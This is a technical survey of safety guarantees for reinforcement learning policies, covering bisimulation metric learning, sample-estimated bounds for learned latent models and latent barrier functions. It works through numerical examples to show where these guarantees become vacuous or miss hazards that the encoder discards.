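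*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) points out that the procedure departs from the theory by replacing the true dynamics with learned ones, using a different Wasserstein distance because it has a simple formula, and measuring distance between latents in two inconsistent ways. These changes violate the conditions under which earlier work proved that a unique metric exists. The convergence theorem for deep bisimulation also assumes that the policy keeps improving, which nobody can guarantee while the encoder it depends on is still being trained.

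The shape of the latent space causes a further mismatch. *PAMD* (2026) observes that deep bisimulation fixes the formula for latent distance in advance. SimSR, a successor, uses one minus the cosine of the angle between two latents, which never exceeds 2. At γ = 0.9, two self-looping states with rewards of 1 and 0 are 10 apart in the exact metric, so training cannot make SimSR's distance match it.

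### How far the learned distance can be off

Write *F*(*d*) for the right-hand side of the metric's formula. The exact metric satisfies *d* = *F*(*d*), while a learned distance *d̂* leaves a *residual*, |*d̂* − *F*(*d̂*)|. Suppose the residual is at most *e* for every pair of states, and let δ be the largest error in *d̂*. Applying *F* to two distance functions shrinks the largest difference between them by a factor of at least γ, as Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, prove for an on-policy version. The error therefore satisfies δ ≤ *e* + γδ, which gives

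δ ≤ *e*/(1 − γ)

The error can be this large. For example, if an encoder gives the two looping states with rewards 1 and 0.9 the same latent, *d̂* is 0 and *F*(*d̂*) is 0.1. The residual is 0.1 and the squared loss is 0.01, but the true distance is 1. At γ = 0.99, the true distance would be 10 for the same residual.

An engineer who knew *e* could still use the learned distance by adding a margin, because two states would differ in value by at most *d̂(s, t)* + *e*/(1 − γ). The margin resembles the disturbance that Abate and colleagues add to a neural abstraction. But training minimizes the average squared residual on sampled pairs, and the largest residual cannot be determined from that average. Suppose 1 state in 1,000 involves a wet floor, and the residual is 1 for every pair containing such a state and 0 for all others. The average loss is then only about 0.002.

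The training residual also uses predicted next latents, so even a residual of zero everywhere would show only that the encoder agrees with the learned dynamics. A solver-based check like those for neural abstractions would need the true transition probabilities and would have to cover pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong bound the effect of such errors on value when an engineer merges states with nearby latents. The table applies their bound to the on-policy metric at γ = 0.9, with rewards between 0 and 1, so all values lie between 0 and 10.

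| Source of error, at most 0.01 everywhere | Allowed error in value |
|---|---|
| Latent distance between merged states | 0.1 |
| Learned distance, compared with the ideal metric for the learned dynamics | 0.1 |
| Estimated reward | 2.0 |
| Predicted next states, measured by Wasserstein distance | 1.8 |

If the estimated reward could be off by 0.05, that term alone would reach 10 and the bound would be vacuous. Each of the four limits must hold at every state, and training doesn't establish any of them. Newer work often assumes what it would need to check. For example, *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) derives a bound on action values by assuming that the learned distance is within a stated error of the true metric. A different approach estimates the errors of a whole learned model from samples, which gives weaker guarantees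 that are easier to check.

Experiments suggest that learned distances often approximate the metric poorly. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared five metric-learning methods with two baselines on 370 combinations of task and noise. They scored each encoder by comparing the average latent distance between observations that differ only in irrelevant noise with the average between randomly chosen observations. An encoder that reproduced the exact metric would score 1, because observations that differ only in noise would be at distance zero.

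Encoders trained on six tasks with the metric loss alone, to isolate its effect, filtered out some noise, but less than encoders trained only to predict their own next latent. Adding the metric loss to the prediction loss generally did not help. In the main comparison, deep bisimulation for control consistently performed worst. Even a high score would not have been a safety bound, because it averages over the observations that one policy visits.

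### Collapse when rewards barely differ

The on-policy metric can fail to distinguish states even when the encoder learns it perfectly. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prove that no distance exceeds the largest difference between states' expected rewards under the current policy, divided by 1 − γ. If all those rewards are zero, every distance is zero, and an encoder that maps every state to a single point minimizes the loss.

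If a robot earns a reward only when it reaches its charger, and at first it never gets there, the on-policy metric merges all states. This is correct for the current policy, under which every state has a value of zero. But the policy chooses actions from the latent, so if every state has the same latent, the robot cannot learn a route to the charger. The original metric avoids this particular collapse because it also compares actions that the policy never takes.

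Penalties for accidents can cause the same problem. If a robot never crashes under its policy, it never receives a penalty, and the metric merges states close to a crash with states far from one. The merged states are equally safe only while the robot follows exactly that policy.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also found the opposite failure. In a pole-balancing task, they cut the range of angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual size. The latents of deep bisimulation grew without limit and the agent failed, while an ordinary learning algorithm without a metric succeeded. They fixed the growth by forcing every latent into a ball of limited size. This guarantee holds for the trained network on every input because the program enforces it, but it only limits how far apart latents can be and does not make their distances correct.

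To prevent collapse, they added a curiosity reward for reaching states the agent predicted badly, and trained the encoder to retain enough information to infer which action led from one state to the next. With these additions, agents learned a pole-swinging task from camera images, with sparse rewards and video playing in the background. Deep bisimulation made no progress on this task. However, the curiosity reward changes the metric, because distances then also reflect differences in how surprising the states are.

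*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) drops the reward term so that a planner can use the learned representations for many tasks, though it acknowledges that the term is crucial for approximating values. Without the reward term, the formula becomes *d* = γ*W*, whose only bounded solution is zero everywhere, so another part of the training has to keep the latents apart.

### Hazards missing from the reward

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. On a wet floor it slides into a shelf. The bump weakens the shelf but does not slow the robot, and no sensor records it. Two states that differ only in whether the floor is wet then give the same rewards, now and later. Their distance is zero in the first round of the calculation, and it stays zero in every later round because we can pair their next states so that each pair differs only in the floor or the damage. The exact metric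 therefore merges the two states, even though one leads to a damaged shelf.

Bisimulation is good at ignoring video backgrounds for the same reason. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric assigns zero distance to observations that differ only in noise that doesn't affect the task. It also assigns zero distance to observations that differ only in a hazard that never affects reward, and more data or a better encoder would not change this.

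Zhang, McAllister and colleagues report that an encoder trained with deep bisimulation learned to disregard clouds, weather and time of day in a simulated highway task. Ignoring rain is harmless if rain changes only the image, but on a real road it also lengthens the braking distance. Whether the metric reflects this depends on what the rewards measure. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong warn that discarding information as irrelevant to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not encountered before.

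An engineer can add a penalty for the hazard, or label hazardous states and require merged states to share a label. Either way, someone has to detect the hazard first. The distance between states also depends on the penalty's size and timing. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 that is certain to come 30 steps later separates two states by only about 0.04. Even when the hazard is labeled, an imperfect encoder may merge safe and unsafe states.

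### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes how the on-policy metric compares rewards. The usual version compares average rewards, so a state whose reward is always 0.5 looks the same as one whose reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The new version draws an action in each state and averages the absolute difference between the two rewards, which is 0.5 in this example. It also replaces the fixed weights 1 and γ with 1 − *c* and *c*, and adjusts *c* during training.

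They added this revision to SimSR and to MICo, another successor of deep bisimulation, and tested both on nine camera-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. Each original method scored below DrQ-v2, a strong algorithm that does not use a metric, on seven of the nine tasks. The revised MICo beat DrQ-v2 on eight and the revised SimSR on all nine. Both revisions also outperformed their originals on three robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The results for all four methods are averages over only three training runs each.

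The paper proves that the revised distance bounds differences in value, but only for the ideal solution with weights 1 and γ. The network trains on sampled pairs with weights 1 − *c* and *c*, where *c* starts at 0.5 and γ is 0.99. At those starting weights, the general bound of Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong adds an error term of 196. Values can differ by at most 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous at that point in training. The revision also makes the ideal distance from the uncertain state to itself nonzero, because two independent draws from that state differ by 0.5 on average too.

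Liang and colleagues address collapse under sparse rewards. They train a network to predict a range of possible rewards for each state, then compare random draws from these predictions instead of the recorded rewards. Because the draws always vary, the ideal distance stays above zero even where every true reward is zero. They also give the agent a bonus for exploring states far from the average state, as measured by this distance.

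Their method had the highest success rate on five of six Meta-World tasks with sparse rewards. On the task of pushing an object back, it reached 98.4%, compared with 65.0% for RAP, an earlier method based on a bisimulation-style distance. The exception was closing a box, where a curiosity-based method reached 97.3% and theirs 96.8%. These figures come from three runs per task. Their method also explored seven simulated mazes more fully than ten competitors, but those tests used the robot's true position and trained no encoder, so they show only that the exploration bonus works.

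The proof that distances stay above zero applies to the ideal metric, and the positive distance comes from noise in the predictor. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ everywhere and all true rewards are zero, the average reward gap is about 1.13σ for every pair of states. This keeps the distances from collapsing to zero but doesn't show which states differ. The accompanying value bound assumes that the predictor's estimate of the immediate reward is correct on average and that the transition probabilities are the true ones. In practice, the predictor is trained on sums of rewards over several steps, and the transitions are learned.

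The paper also proves that the exploration bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof works for any fixed function of the state, even one computed by a badly trained network. But the bonus in the experiments also depends on the chosen action and on averages over each training batch, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

Both repairs help agents earn more reward, but neither bounds the trained encoder's worst-case error. Both still base their distances on rewards, so they would not detect the weakened shelf.

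## Learned latent models with guarantees estimated from samples

The bounds on a learned bisimulation metric require errors to be small at every state, and training cannot show that they are this small. Another option is to run a policy, measure how well a learned model predicts the system on average, and use that to bound the difference between the model's failure probabilities and the real ones. This requires being able to run the system, but not having equations for it. The resulting average-case bound is too loose to certify anything in the published experiments.

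### Reward loss and transition loss

Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, trained an encoder φ together with a latent model, which is a Markov decision process whose states are latents. The latent model has its own rewards *R̄* and transition probabilities *P̄*. Two losses measure how far these are from the real ones:

*L_R* = average of |*R(s, a)* − *R̄(φ(s), a)*|

*L_P* = average of *W*(*φP(s, a)*, *P̄(φ(s), a)*)

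Here *φP(s, a)* is the distribution of latents produced by encoding the next state after the real system takes action *a* in state *s*, and *W* is the Wasserstein distance. Gelada and colleagues proved that minimizing the two losses makes the latents a good representation of the states and the latent model a good model of the environment. In Atari games, agents scored much higher when they also trained on these losses.

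Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) adapted the idea to verification in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. DeepMDP's bisimulation bound required the losses to be small over the whole state space, and its training method assumed a deterministic environment. Delgrange and colleagues proved bounds that use only the average loss over the states a policy visits, and they allowed the environment to be stochastic.

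They also made the set of latents finite, so that a model checker can process it, and set the distance between any two different latents to 1. The Wasserstein distance then equals the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so *L_P* always lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the real system moves to latent A with probability 0.7 and to B with probability 0.3, and the model predicts 0.5 for each, the distance is 0.2.

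### Distilling a policy into a finite model

The method starts from a policy already trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It trains the encoder, the latent model and a second, *distilled* policy on recorded runs of the original policy. The distilled policy imitates the original but chooses its actions from the latent alone, so it can run in both the latent model and the real environment. The original cannot run in the latent model because it may act differently in two states that share a latent.

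Each latent state is a string of bits, some of which hold labels such as "the pole has tilted too far". A fixed function computes these labels from the full state. The bisimulation distance used here can compare labels as well as rewards, so a labeled failure can contribute to the distance even if it never affects the reward.

The 2021 method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct the recorded states, actions and rewards from latents and to predict the next latent. The method measures prediction error differently from *L_P*, so better training scores do not necessarily improve the guarantee. The encoder also tended to collapse, mapping every state to one or two latents, and Delgrange and colleagues needed several training tricks to prevent this.

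In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) put *L_R* and *L_P* directly into the training objective. They also added a term that compares how often the original policy makes each latent transition with how often the distilled policy makes it in the latent model. Training was up to ten times faster, and they observed no collapse.

The new method also predicts the bits of the next latent state one at a time, because treating them as independent can distort the model badly. In one example from the paper, a state leads to a goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. The best model with independent bits gives a probability of 1/4 to latent states labeled both goal and unsafe, which never occur. Its total variation distance from the true probabilities is 0.56.

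### Estimating the losses from runs

To estimate the losses, the engineer runs the distilled policy in the real environment. *L_R* is easy to estimate by averaging the differences between real and predicted rewards. *L_P* is harder because each step shows only one next state, not the whole distribution. Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it instead:

*L̂_P* = average of 1 − *P̄*(*φ(s′)* | *φ(s)*, *a*)

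This is one minus the probability the model gave to the latent that actually came next. To get within ε of the upper limit with confidence 1 − δ, the engineer needs ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps. The 2021 experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,400 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Its standard form requires independent samples, so a careful engineer would sample from many separate runs or space the samples far apart.

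In a random environment, the estimate can be much higher than the true loss. Suppose the system moves to A or B with equal probability, and the model predicts exactly that. The true *L_P* is zero, but the model gives a probability of only 0.5 to whichever latent state comes next, so the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in practice, but an engineer can't tell how much lower from the estimate alone.

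### The two bounds

Let *e* be the average bisimulation distance between a state and its latent, where each state counts in proportion to how often the distilled policy visits it in the long run. Delgrange and colleagues scale the distance so that it never exceeds 1. Three things contribute to *e*:

- the difference in immediate rewards adds at most *L_R*;
- differences between the real and predicted next latents add at most γ*L_P*, because no distance exceeds 1;
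- the distance between the next state and its own latent adds γ*e*, because in the long run the next state has the same distribution as the current one.

So *e* ≤ *L_R* + γ*L_P* + γ*e*, which gives the bound on the average distance:

*e* ≤ (*L_R* + γ*L_P*)/(1 − γ)

The discounted probability of reaching a labeled failure does not depend on rewards, and it differs between the system and the model by at most γ*L_P*/(1 − γ) on average.

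The other bound applies to two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ that share a latent. If ξ(*s*) is the fraction of time that the system spends in state *s*, then

*d*(*s*₁, *s*₂) ≤ (*L_R* + γ*L_P*)/(1 − γ) · (1/ξ(*s*₁) + 1/ξ(*s*₂))

The extra factor appears because a rarely visited state can have a large error without affecting the average much. For example, suppose *L_R* is 0, *L_P* is 0.0001 and γ is 0.99, so the average distance is at most 0.0099. A robot spends 1 step in 10 in one state on a dry floor, and 1 step in 1,000 in the matching state on a wet floor. If the encoder merges the two states, the factor is 1,010 and the bound is about 10, although no distance can exceed 1. The bound is loosest for rare states, where many failures begin. In a continuous state space, an individual state usually has probability zero, which makes the bound infinite.

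### How model error grows with the horizon

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is 9 at γ = 0.9, 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999. It reflects the number of steps over which prediction errors can add up before discounting makes them negligible.

For small losses, the bound is close to the best possible. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.001 at each step and then restarts, and the latent model omits this failure. *L_P* is then about 0.001, and at γ = 0.99 the bound is 0.099. The true discounted failure probability is 0.090, while the model's is zero, so a sharper proof could not remove the factor in general.

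The factor also gives a test of whether a bound is vacuous. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if *L_P* is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. The table applies this test to the 2023 results, which cover five standard control problems at that discount factor.

| Environment | Latents | *L_R* | *L_P* | γ*L_P*/(1 − γ) | Failure value in the latent model |
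|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

All five bounds are vacuous. Even for LunarLander, which has the lowest transition loss, the theorem guarantees only that the real and predicted failure probabilities differ by at most 13 on average. The loss would have to be about 13 times smaller for the bound to fall below 1, the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

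The 2021 results have the same problem. Most transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6, and Delgrange and colleagues wrote that these values limit the expected difference between the two models. For labeled failures, their inequality multiplies the values by γ/(1 − γ), so the claim follows only if γ is at most 0.5.

A lower discount factor would shrink the bounds but give less weight to later failures. CartPole's bound falls below 1 only if γ is below about 0.71, and at that value a failure ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.03.

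Sampling error grows by the same factor. An error of 0.01 in the estimate of *L_P* becomes an error of 0.99 in the bound, which makes the bound useless even if the measured loss is close to zero. Keeping the sampling error in the final bound to 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 150 million steps, according to a formula in later work from the same group.

### A model with a low loss that misses every crash

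When a bound is vacuous, the model's real error could be small or large. Suppose a robot starts 10 m from a wall, drives into it at 0.1 m per step and then restarts. The encoder keeps only the distance rounded down to a whole meter, so the latent stays the same in nine steps out of ten.

In one possible latent model, the robot never leaves its current meter. This is right nine times out of ten, so the model's *L_P* is about 0.1, lower than any value in the table, but the model predicts that the robot will never crash. In a better model, the robot moves on to the next meter with probability 0.1 at each step. This model correctly predicts a crash after about 100 steps on average, but its *L_P* is about 0.18, so choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the one that predicts no crash.

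The term that compares transition frequencies should penalize the first model during training. However, the bound contains only *L_R* and *L_P*, so it gives the first model the better guarantee.

### What the failure values establish

The latent model has at most 16,384 latents, so model checking by *value iteration* is practical. The program sets the failure value to 1 in every latent labeled as a failure and starts the others at 0. It then repeatedly replaces each of the other values with γ times the expected value at the next latent, until the values converge. The result is the discounted failure probability of the distilled policy in the latent model.

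CartPole's value of 0.032 is therefore reliable for the latent model. It would also hold for the real CartPole, within a margin, if the bound were informative. MountainCar's value of 0 means that the car always reaches its goal in the model, but the bound allows any failure probability in the real environment.

The values are also easy to misread because they are discounted. A value of 0.070 could mean a 7% chance of failing immediately or a certain failure after about 264 steps. In LunarLander, failure means ending an episode without a safe landing, so it always comes at the end. If episodes lasted 100 steps, a value of 0.070 would correspond to a failure probability of about 19%.

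Moreover, the failure values are for the start of an episode, while the average bound covers all the states that the policy visits. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, derived a bound for the start, which also multiplies the loss by the average length of an episode:

difference at the start ≤ *L_P* · (average episode length)/(1 − γ)

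With CartPole's loss and episodes of 100 steps, this is about 4,000.

The 2023 paper also reports the gap between the total discounted reward in the environment and in the latent model, which was 0.04 for LunarLander and 3.7 for CartPole. These gaps were measured in tests and come without a bound. They concern only rewards, and the paper does not compare the failure values with failure rates observed in the environment.

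Such a comparison would have needed little data. The 2021 experiments used 33,400 steps to estimate the losses, enough for 334 independent episodes of 100 steps. Counting failures in those episodes would give the failure rate to within about 9.5 percentage points, with the same 99.5% confidence. For this one question, direct testing gives a far better guarantee than the latent model.

### Assumptions

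The guarantees depend on three main assumptions besides the sampling conditions.

**The system must be ergodic.** Under any policy, it must keep returning to the same set of states, so that the long-run frequencies ξ exist and do not depend on where the system starts. Simulated tasks that restart after each episode meet this condition, but a robot that can break permanently meets it only if a repair or replacement counts as a restart. Without ergodicity, the guarantees cover only the states in which the system eventually settles, and a failure may happen before it settles.

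**The latent state must preserve the labels exactly.** The method copies the labels into the latent state, so the encoder cannot lose them. But someone must supply a function that computes the labels correctly. This is easy when, for example, a label depends on a pole's angle and the state includes that angle. If the state is a camera image, the function may have to be another trained network, and the bounds do not cover that network's errors.

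**The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy.** An engineer who relies on them has to deploy that policy instead of the original. In the five control problems, the distilled policy performed about as well as the original. Delgrange and colleagues found distillation laborious for policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for some simulated robots.

### The case for the method

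Delgrange and colleagues argue that their training procedure produces a latent model whose distance from the environment is already bounded, and that this bound makes model checking possible. Many complex properties are built from the simpler property of reaching a set of states, so an engineer with a good latent model could check many properties without designing a new test for each. Their method needs only the ability to run the environment, whereas most other ways of verifying learned policies need a model of it. They also argue that distillation can make a policy more robust, because it assigns the same action to states that behave alike.

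The argument is sound when the losses are small, since both bounds go to zero with them. In the experiments, training reduces the losses, but not nearly enough at γ = 0.99. A finite model of a continuous system also inevitably loses precision, as the robot example shows, and Delgrange and colleagues do not expect the losses to reach zero. More latents would help but would also slow model checking, which is why the 2023 experiments used fewer latents for LunarLander than the 2021 ones.

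If a model of the environment is available, a verifier can avoid relying on averages. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group states into regions and bound the probability of the policy choosing each action anywhere in a region. They also calculate a region that contains every possible next state. A model checker then finds the highest failure probability that these bounds allow within a fixed number of steps. They prove that the real failure probability is no higher than this value for any starting state, including rare ones. The value can be too high to be useful if the regions are coarse, so their program splits regions where necessary.

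### Composing verified policies

A latent model has a clearer advantage over direct testing when an engineer wants to combine policies in ways that nobody has tried. In the 2024 paper, an agent crosses a grid of rooms while avoiding moving adversaries. Delgrange and colleagues trained one policy for each of the four exit directions, and a planner chooses which policy to use in each room. These policies act on latents from the start, so they need no separate distillation.

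The planner chooses a route using a small model whose states record the current room and the direction from which the agent entered it. The probability of moving on to the next room is the policy's discounted success value in the latent model. Multiplying these values along a route gives the right discount for the whole route, because if the agent spends *i* steps in one room and *j* in the next, γ^*i* · γ^*j* = γ^(*i*+*j*). Delgrange and colleagues prove that the best planner needs to remember only the current room and the direction of entry.

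Combining the guarantees is harder. The loss in each room is an average over the states the agent visited in training, where it started from chosen positions. In the full grid, the positions of the agent and the adversaries when the agent enters a room depend on what happened in earlier rooms. Delgrange and colleagues warn that the loss in the full grid could be completely unrelated to the losses measured in training.

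They prove a link between the two under the assumption that training covers every state that the agent can meet in the full grid:

loss in the full grid ≤ *L_I* + (κ/*c*) · (average loss in the rooms)

*L_I* is the error in a learned model of how the agent enters rooms, and *c* is the lowest probability, over all rooms and directions, that the agent neither leaves the room nor restarts at a given step. The factor κ accounts for differences between training and the full grid. If the same entry states occur in both, κ can be the largest ratio between a state's probabilities in the two, raised to the power of the number of states. With 400 states whose probabilities differ by at most 10%, κ could be as large as 3.6 × 10¹⁶, so the theorem gives a useful limit only if the entry probabilities match almost perfectly or the number of states is very small.

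The measured losses for the four policies were between 0.48 and 0.78, so the bounds would have been vacuous even with κ = 1. The paper also compares the planner's predictions with actual runs at γ = 0.99. All values in the table are for success, meaning the agent reaches the target before running out of lives.

| Rooms | Lives | Success rate in runs | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
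|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The approach produced controllers that worked well in the smaller grids. A standard algorithm trained on the whole nine-room grid never learned to reach the target, even with three lives and extra rewards for getting closer. The four policies, trained in nine-room grids, also worked in 25-room grids without further training.

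The predictions were much less accurate. The model was too optimistic in all five cases, by a factor of about 2 in the first and more than 20 in the others, although Delgrange and colleagues describe its predictions as close to the observed values. Some of this error may concern how quickly the agent succeeds rather than how safely it acts. With nine rooms and three lives, the agent succeeded in 70% of runs, so an observed value of 0.010 means that successful runs took at least 420 steps on average. The predicted value of 0.434 would require some runs to finish within 83 steps. The paper does not give undiscounted predictions, which would show how much the model also overestimated the chance of success.

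## Safety information that the encoder discards

The guarantees of Delgrange and colleagues assume that the latent state preserves every failure label exactly, but most encoders don't guarantee this. As the braking example showed, if an encoder discards information that safety depends on, verification can certify an unsafe system even when the latent model is perfect.

### The margin for model error

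Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out what a safety proof in latent space implies about the real system. In their setting, an encoder *E* turns the state *x* into a latent *z*, a controller chooses actions from *z* alone, and a latent model *f_z* predicts how *z* moves. Their condition, *approximate conjugacy*, compares this prediction with the latent's true motion:

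‖∂*E*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) − *f_z*(*E*(*x*))‖ ≤ γ for every *x* in a stated region

Here *f*(*x*) is the rate at which the real state changes under the controller, and the matrix ∂*E*(*x*) converts it into the rate at which the latent changes. γ is a model error, not a discount factor. It resembles the ε of a neural abstraction, but it covers only the latent's motion, not the full state's.

The safety proof uses a *latent barrier function* φ, which works like the water tank's barrier certificate except that it assigns numbers to latents and its safe values are zero or more. In the latent model, φ cannot fall faster than α times its current value. With α = 4, φ can fall at a rate of up to 2 when it is 0.5, but it cannot fall at all when it is 0, so it never becomes negative.

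In the real system, the latent's motion can differ from the model's by up to γ. If φ changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between latents, it can fall faster than the model allows by up to *L*γ:

dφ/d*t* ≥ −αφ − *L*γ

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −*L*γ/α, so if φ starts above that value, it never drops below it. The engineer therefore needs a margin of *L*γ/α.

Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two cars that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. They chose the latent by hand, and it contains the cars' relative position and the heading of the car they control. An unmodeled disturbance can change that car's motion by up to 1, so γ = 1. With *L* = 1 and α = 2, the margin is 0.5, so the controller has to aim for a distance of 5. In their simulation, the cars kept the required distance even though the disturbance always pushed them toward each other.

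The margin can be much larger for trained models. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a latent model of a drone carrying a hanging load, a system with 16 state variables. The largest model error they observed was 2.46. For each of their three barrier functions, the resulting term *L*γ exceeded the slack built into the controller, so the safety proof did not transfer to the drone. The true worst-case error could be higher, because 2.46 is the maximum over 547 recorded steps.

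A collapsed encoder, whose latent never moves, can have γ = 0, so a small γ does not show that an encoder is good. Lutkus and colleagues note that training a decoder to reconstruct the state helps prevent collapse. Their safety theorem also requires that no unsafe state be encoded to a latent with φ ≥ −*L*γ/α. The two-car example meets this requirement because the latent determines the distance between the cars.

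### A hidden coordinate that grows without limit

Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which γ is zero but the second requirement fails. Its state has two coordinates, and *u* is the controller's action:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *u* + *c* · *x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *b* · *x*₁ − *a* · *x*₂

The encoder keeps only *x*₁, so *z* = *x*₁. True safety is *h* = (1 − *x*₁) − ℓ*x*₂, where ℓ is a positive constant and a negative *h* again means the state is unsafe. For example, *x*₁ could be a robot's position, with a wall at 1, and *x*₂ could measure how far its battery temperature is above normal.

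In the counterexample, *c* is 0, so the temperature never affects the position, and *a* is negative, so heat produces more heat. Let *a* = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, with the robot standing still at *x*₁ = 0 and the controller doing nothing. The table compares two runs, one starting at *x*₂ = 0 and the other at *x*₂ = 0.1. In the second run, *x*₂ grows as 0.1e^*t*.

| Time | Latent in both runs | *h*, normal battery | *x*₂, warm battery | *h*, warm battery |
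|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 | −1.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 40 | −19 |

The warm robot becomes unsafe after about 3 units of time. The latent model d*z*/d*t* = *u* is exact in both runs, so γ = 0. The function φ(*z*) = 1 − *z* is a valid latent barrier function, and it equals 1 throughout.

No other function of the latent would work, because a certificate must not exceed the lowest true safety value among the states that share a latent, and here there is no lowest value. This is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, whose second requirement cannot be met in this system because every latent is shared by some unsafe state.

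A monitor that reads only latents and actions cannot detect the failure, because both runs produce the same latents and actions at every moment. Even a monitor that remembers the whole history computes the same output for both runs, so if it raises an alarm for the warm battery, it also raises one for the normal battery. Comparing predicted latents with actual ones does not help, because the difference is always zero. Trying other actions does not help either, because *x*₂ does not influence the latent under any of them. The engineer has to change what the encoder keeps or add a separate measurement of *x*₂.

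Mootz and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated cart-pole, in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Their encoder kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity, which are enough to balance the pole. In one run the cart started at rest in the center, and in the other it started 1.5 m from the center, moving outward. The two runs had identical latents, but the first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

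### Why the counterexample needs all three conditions

The hidden coordinate in the counterexample cannot be observed from the latent, is unstable, and reduces true safety without limit as it grows. The impossibility argument requires all three conditions.

**Unobservable.** Suppose *c* = 1 and *b* = 0, so that the battery's temperature affects the robot's speed. With no action, both coordinates change at the same rate, so *x*₂ − *x*₁ keeps its starting value. An engineer can then work out the temperature from the position, as accurately as that starting value is known. More generally, *x*₂ can be calculated as (d*z*/d*t* − *u*)/*c*, but a small *c* magnifies measurement errors. At *c* = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured speed becomes an error of 1 in *x*₂.

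If *a* is positive, the battery loses heat faster when it is hotter. Its temperature then stays bounded as long as the robot's position does, so true safety has a minimum on each fiber.

**Safety unbounded below.** Suppose the harm from heat levels off, so that *h* = (1 − *x*₁) − ℓ tanh(*x*₂). Because tanh never exceeds 1, φ(*z*) = 1 − *z* − ℓ never overstates safety. With ℓ = 0.5, the robot is safe at any temperature as long as *x*₁ is at most 0.5. A certificate therefore exists even though the temperature is still hidden and grows without limit.

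### The fiber defect

When safety does have a lowest value on each fiber, the engineer can allow for the hidden coordinate with a second margin. Mootz and colleagues pick a reference state *x_z* on each fiber and define the *fiber defect* as the largest amount by which safety can drop below its value there:

*D*(*z*) = sup { *h*(*x_z*) − *h*(*x*) : *x* reachable, *x* on the fiber over *z* }

Their example is the same system with *b* = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The robot is at *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8, and the reference state has *x*₂ = 0. The latent barrier function is still 1 − *z*.

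| *a* | Upper limit of *x*₂ | φ | Fiber defect | Lower limit of true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The value of φ is 0.5 in every row, although the system is safe in the first row and unsafe in the third. Subtracting the defect from φ gives the correct lower limit.

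Better sensors do not reduce the defect if the encoder discards what they measure, because the fiber stays the same. Wu and colleagues study a different uncertainty, which comes from noisy measurements of the state and would shrink if the measurements were more precise. They evaluate φ over every state consistent with the measurements. Checking only the central estimate falsely indicated safety in 4.1% of their evaluations.

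### The transfer theorem and its two margins

The transfer theorem of Mootz and colleagues has three conditions:

- φ satisfies the barrier condition in the latent model, whose error is at most γ;
- the fiber defect is at most *D* on every reachable fiber;
- φ(*z*) is no higher than the true safety of the reference state, *h*(*x_z*).

If the system starts with φ at or above −*L*γ/α, then at all later times

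*h*(*x*) ≥ φ(*z*) − *D*(*z*) ≥ −(*L*γ/α + *D*)

φ never drops below −*L*γ/α, by the argument of Lutkus and colleagues. The reference state on the current fiber is at least as safe as φ indicates, and the real state is less safe than the reference state by at most the defect.

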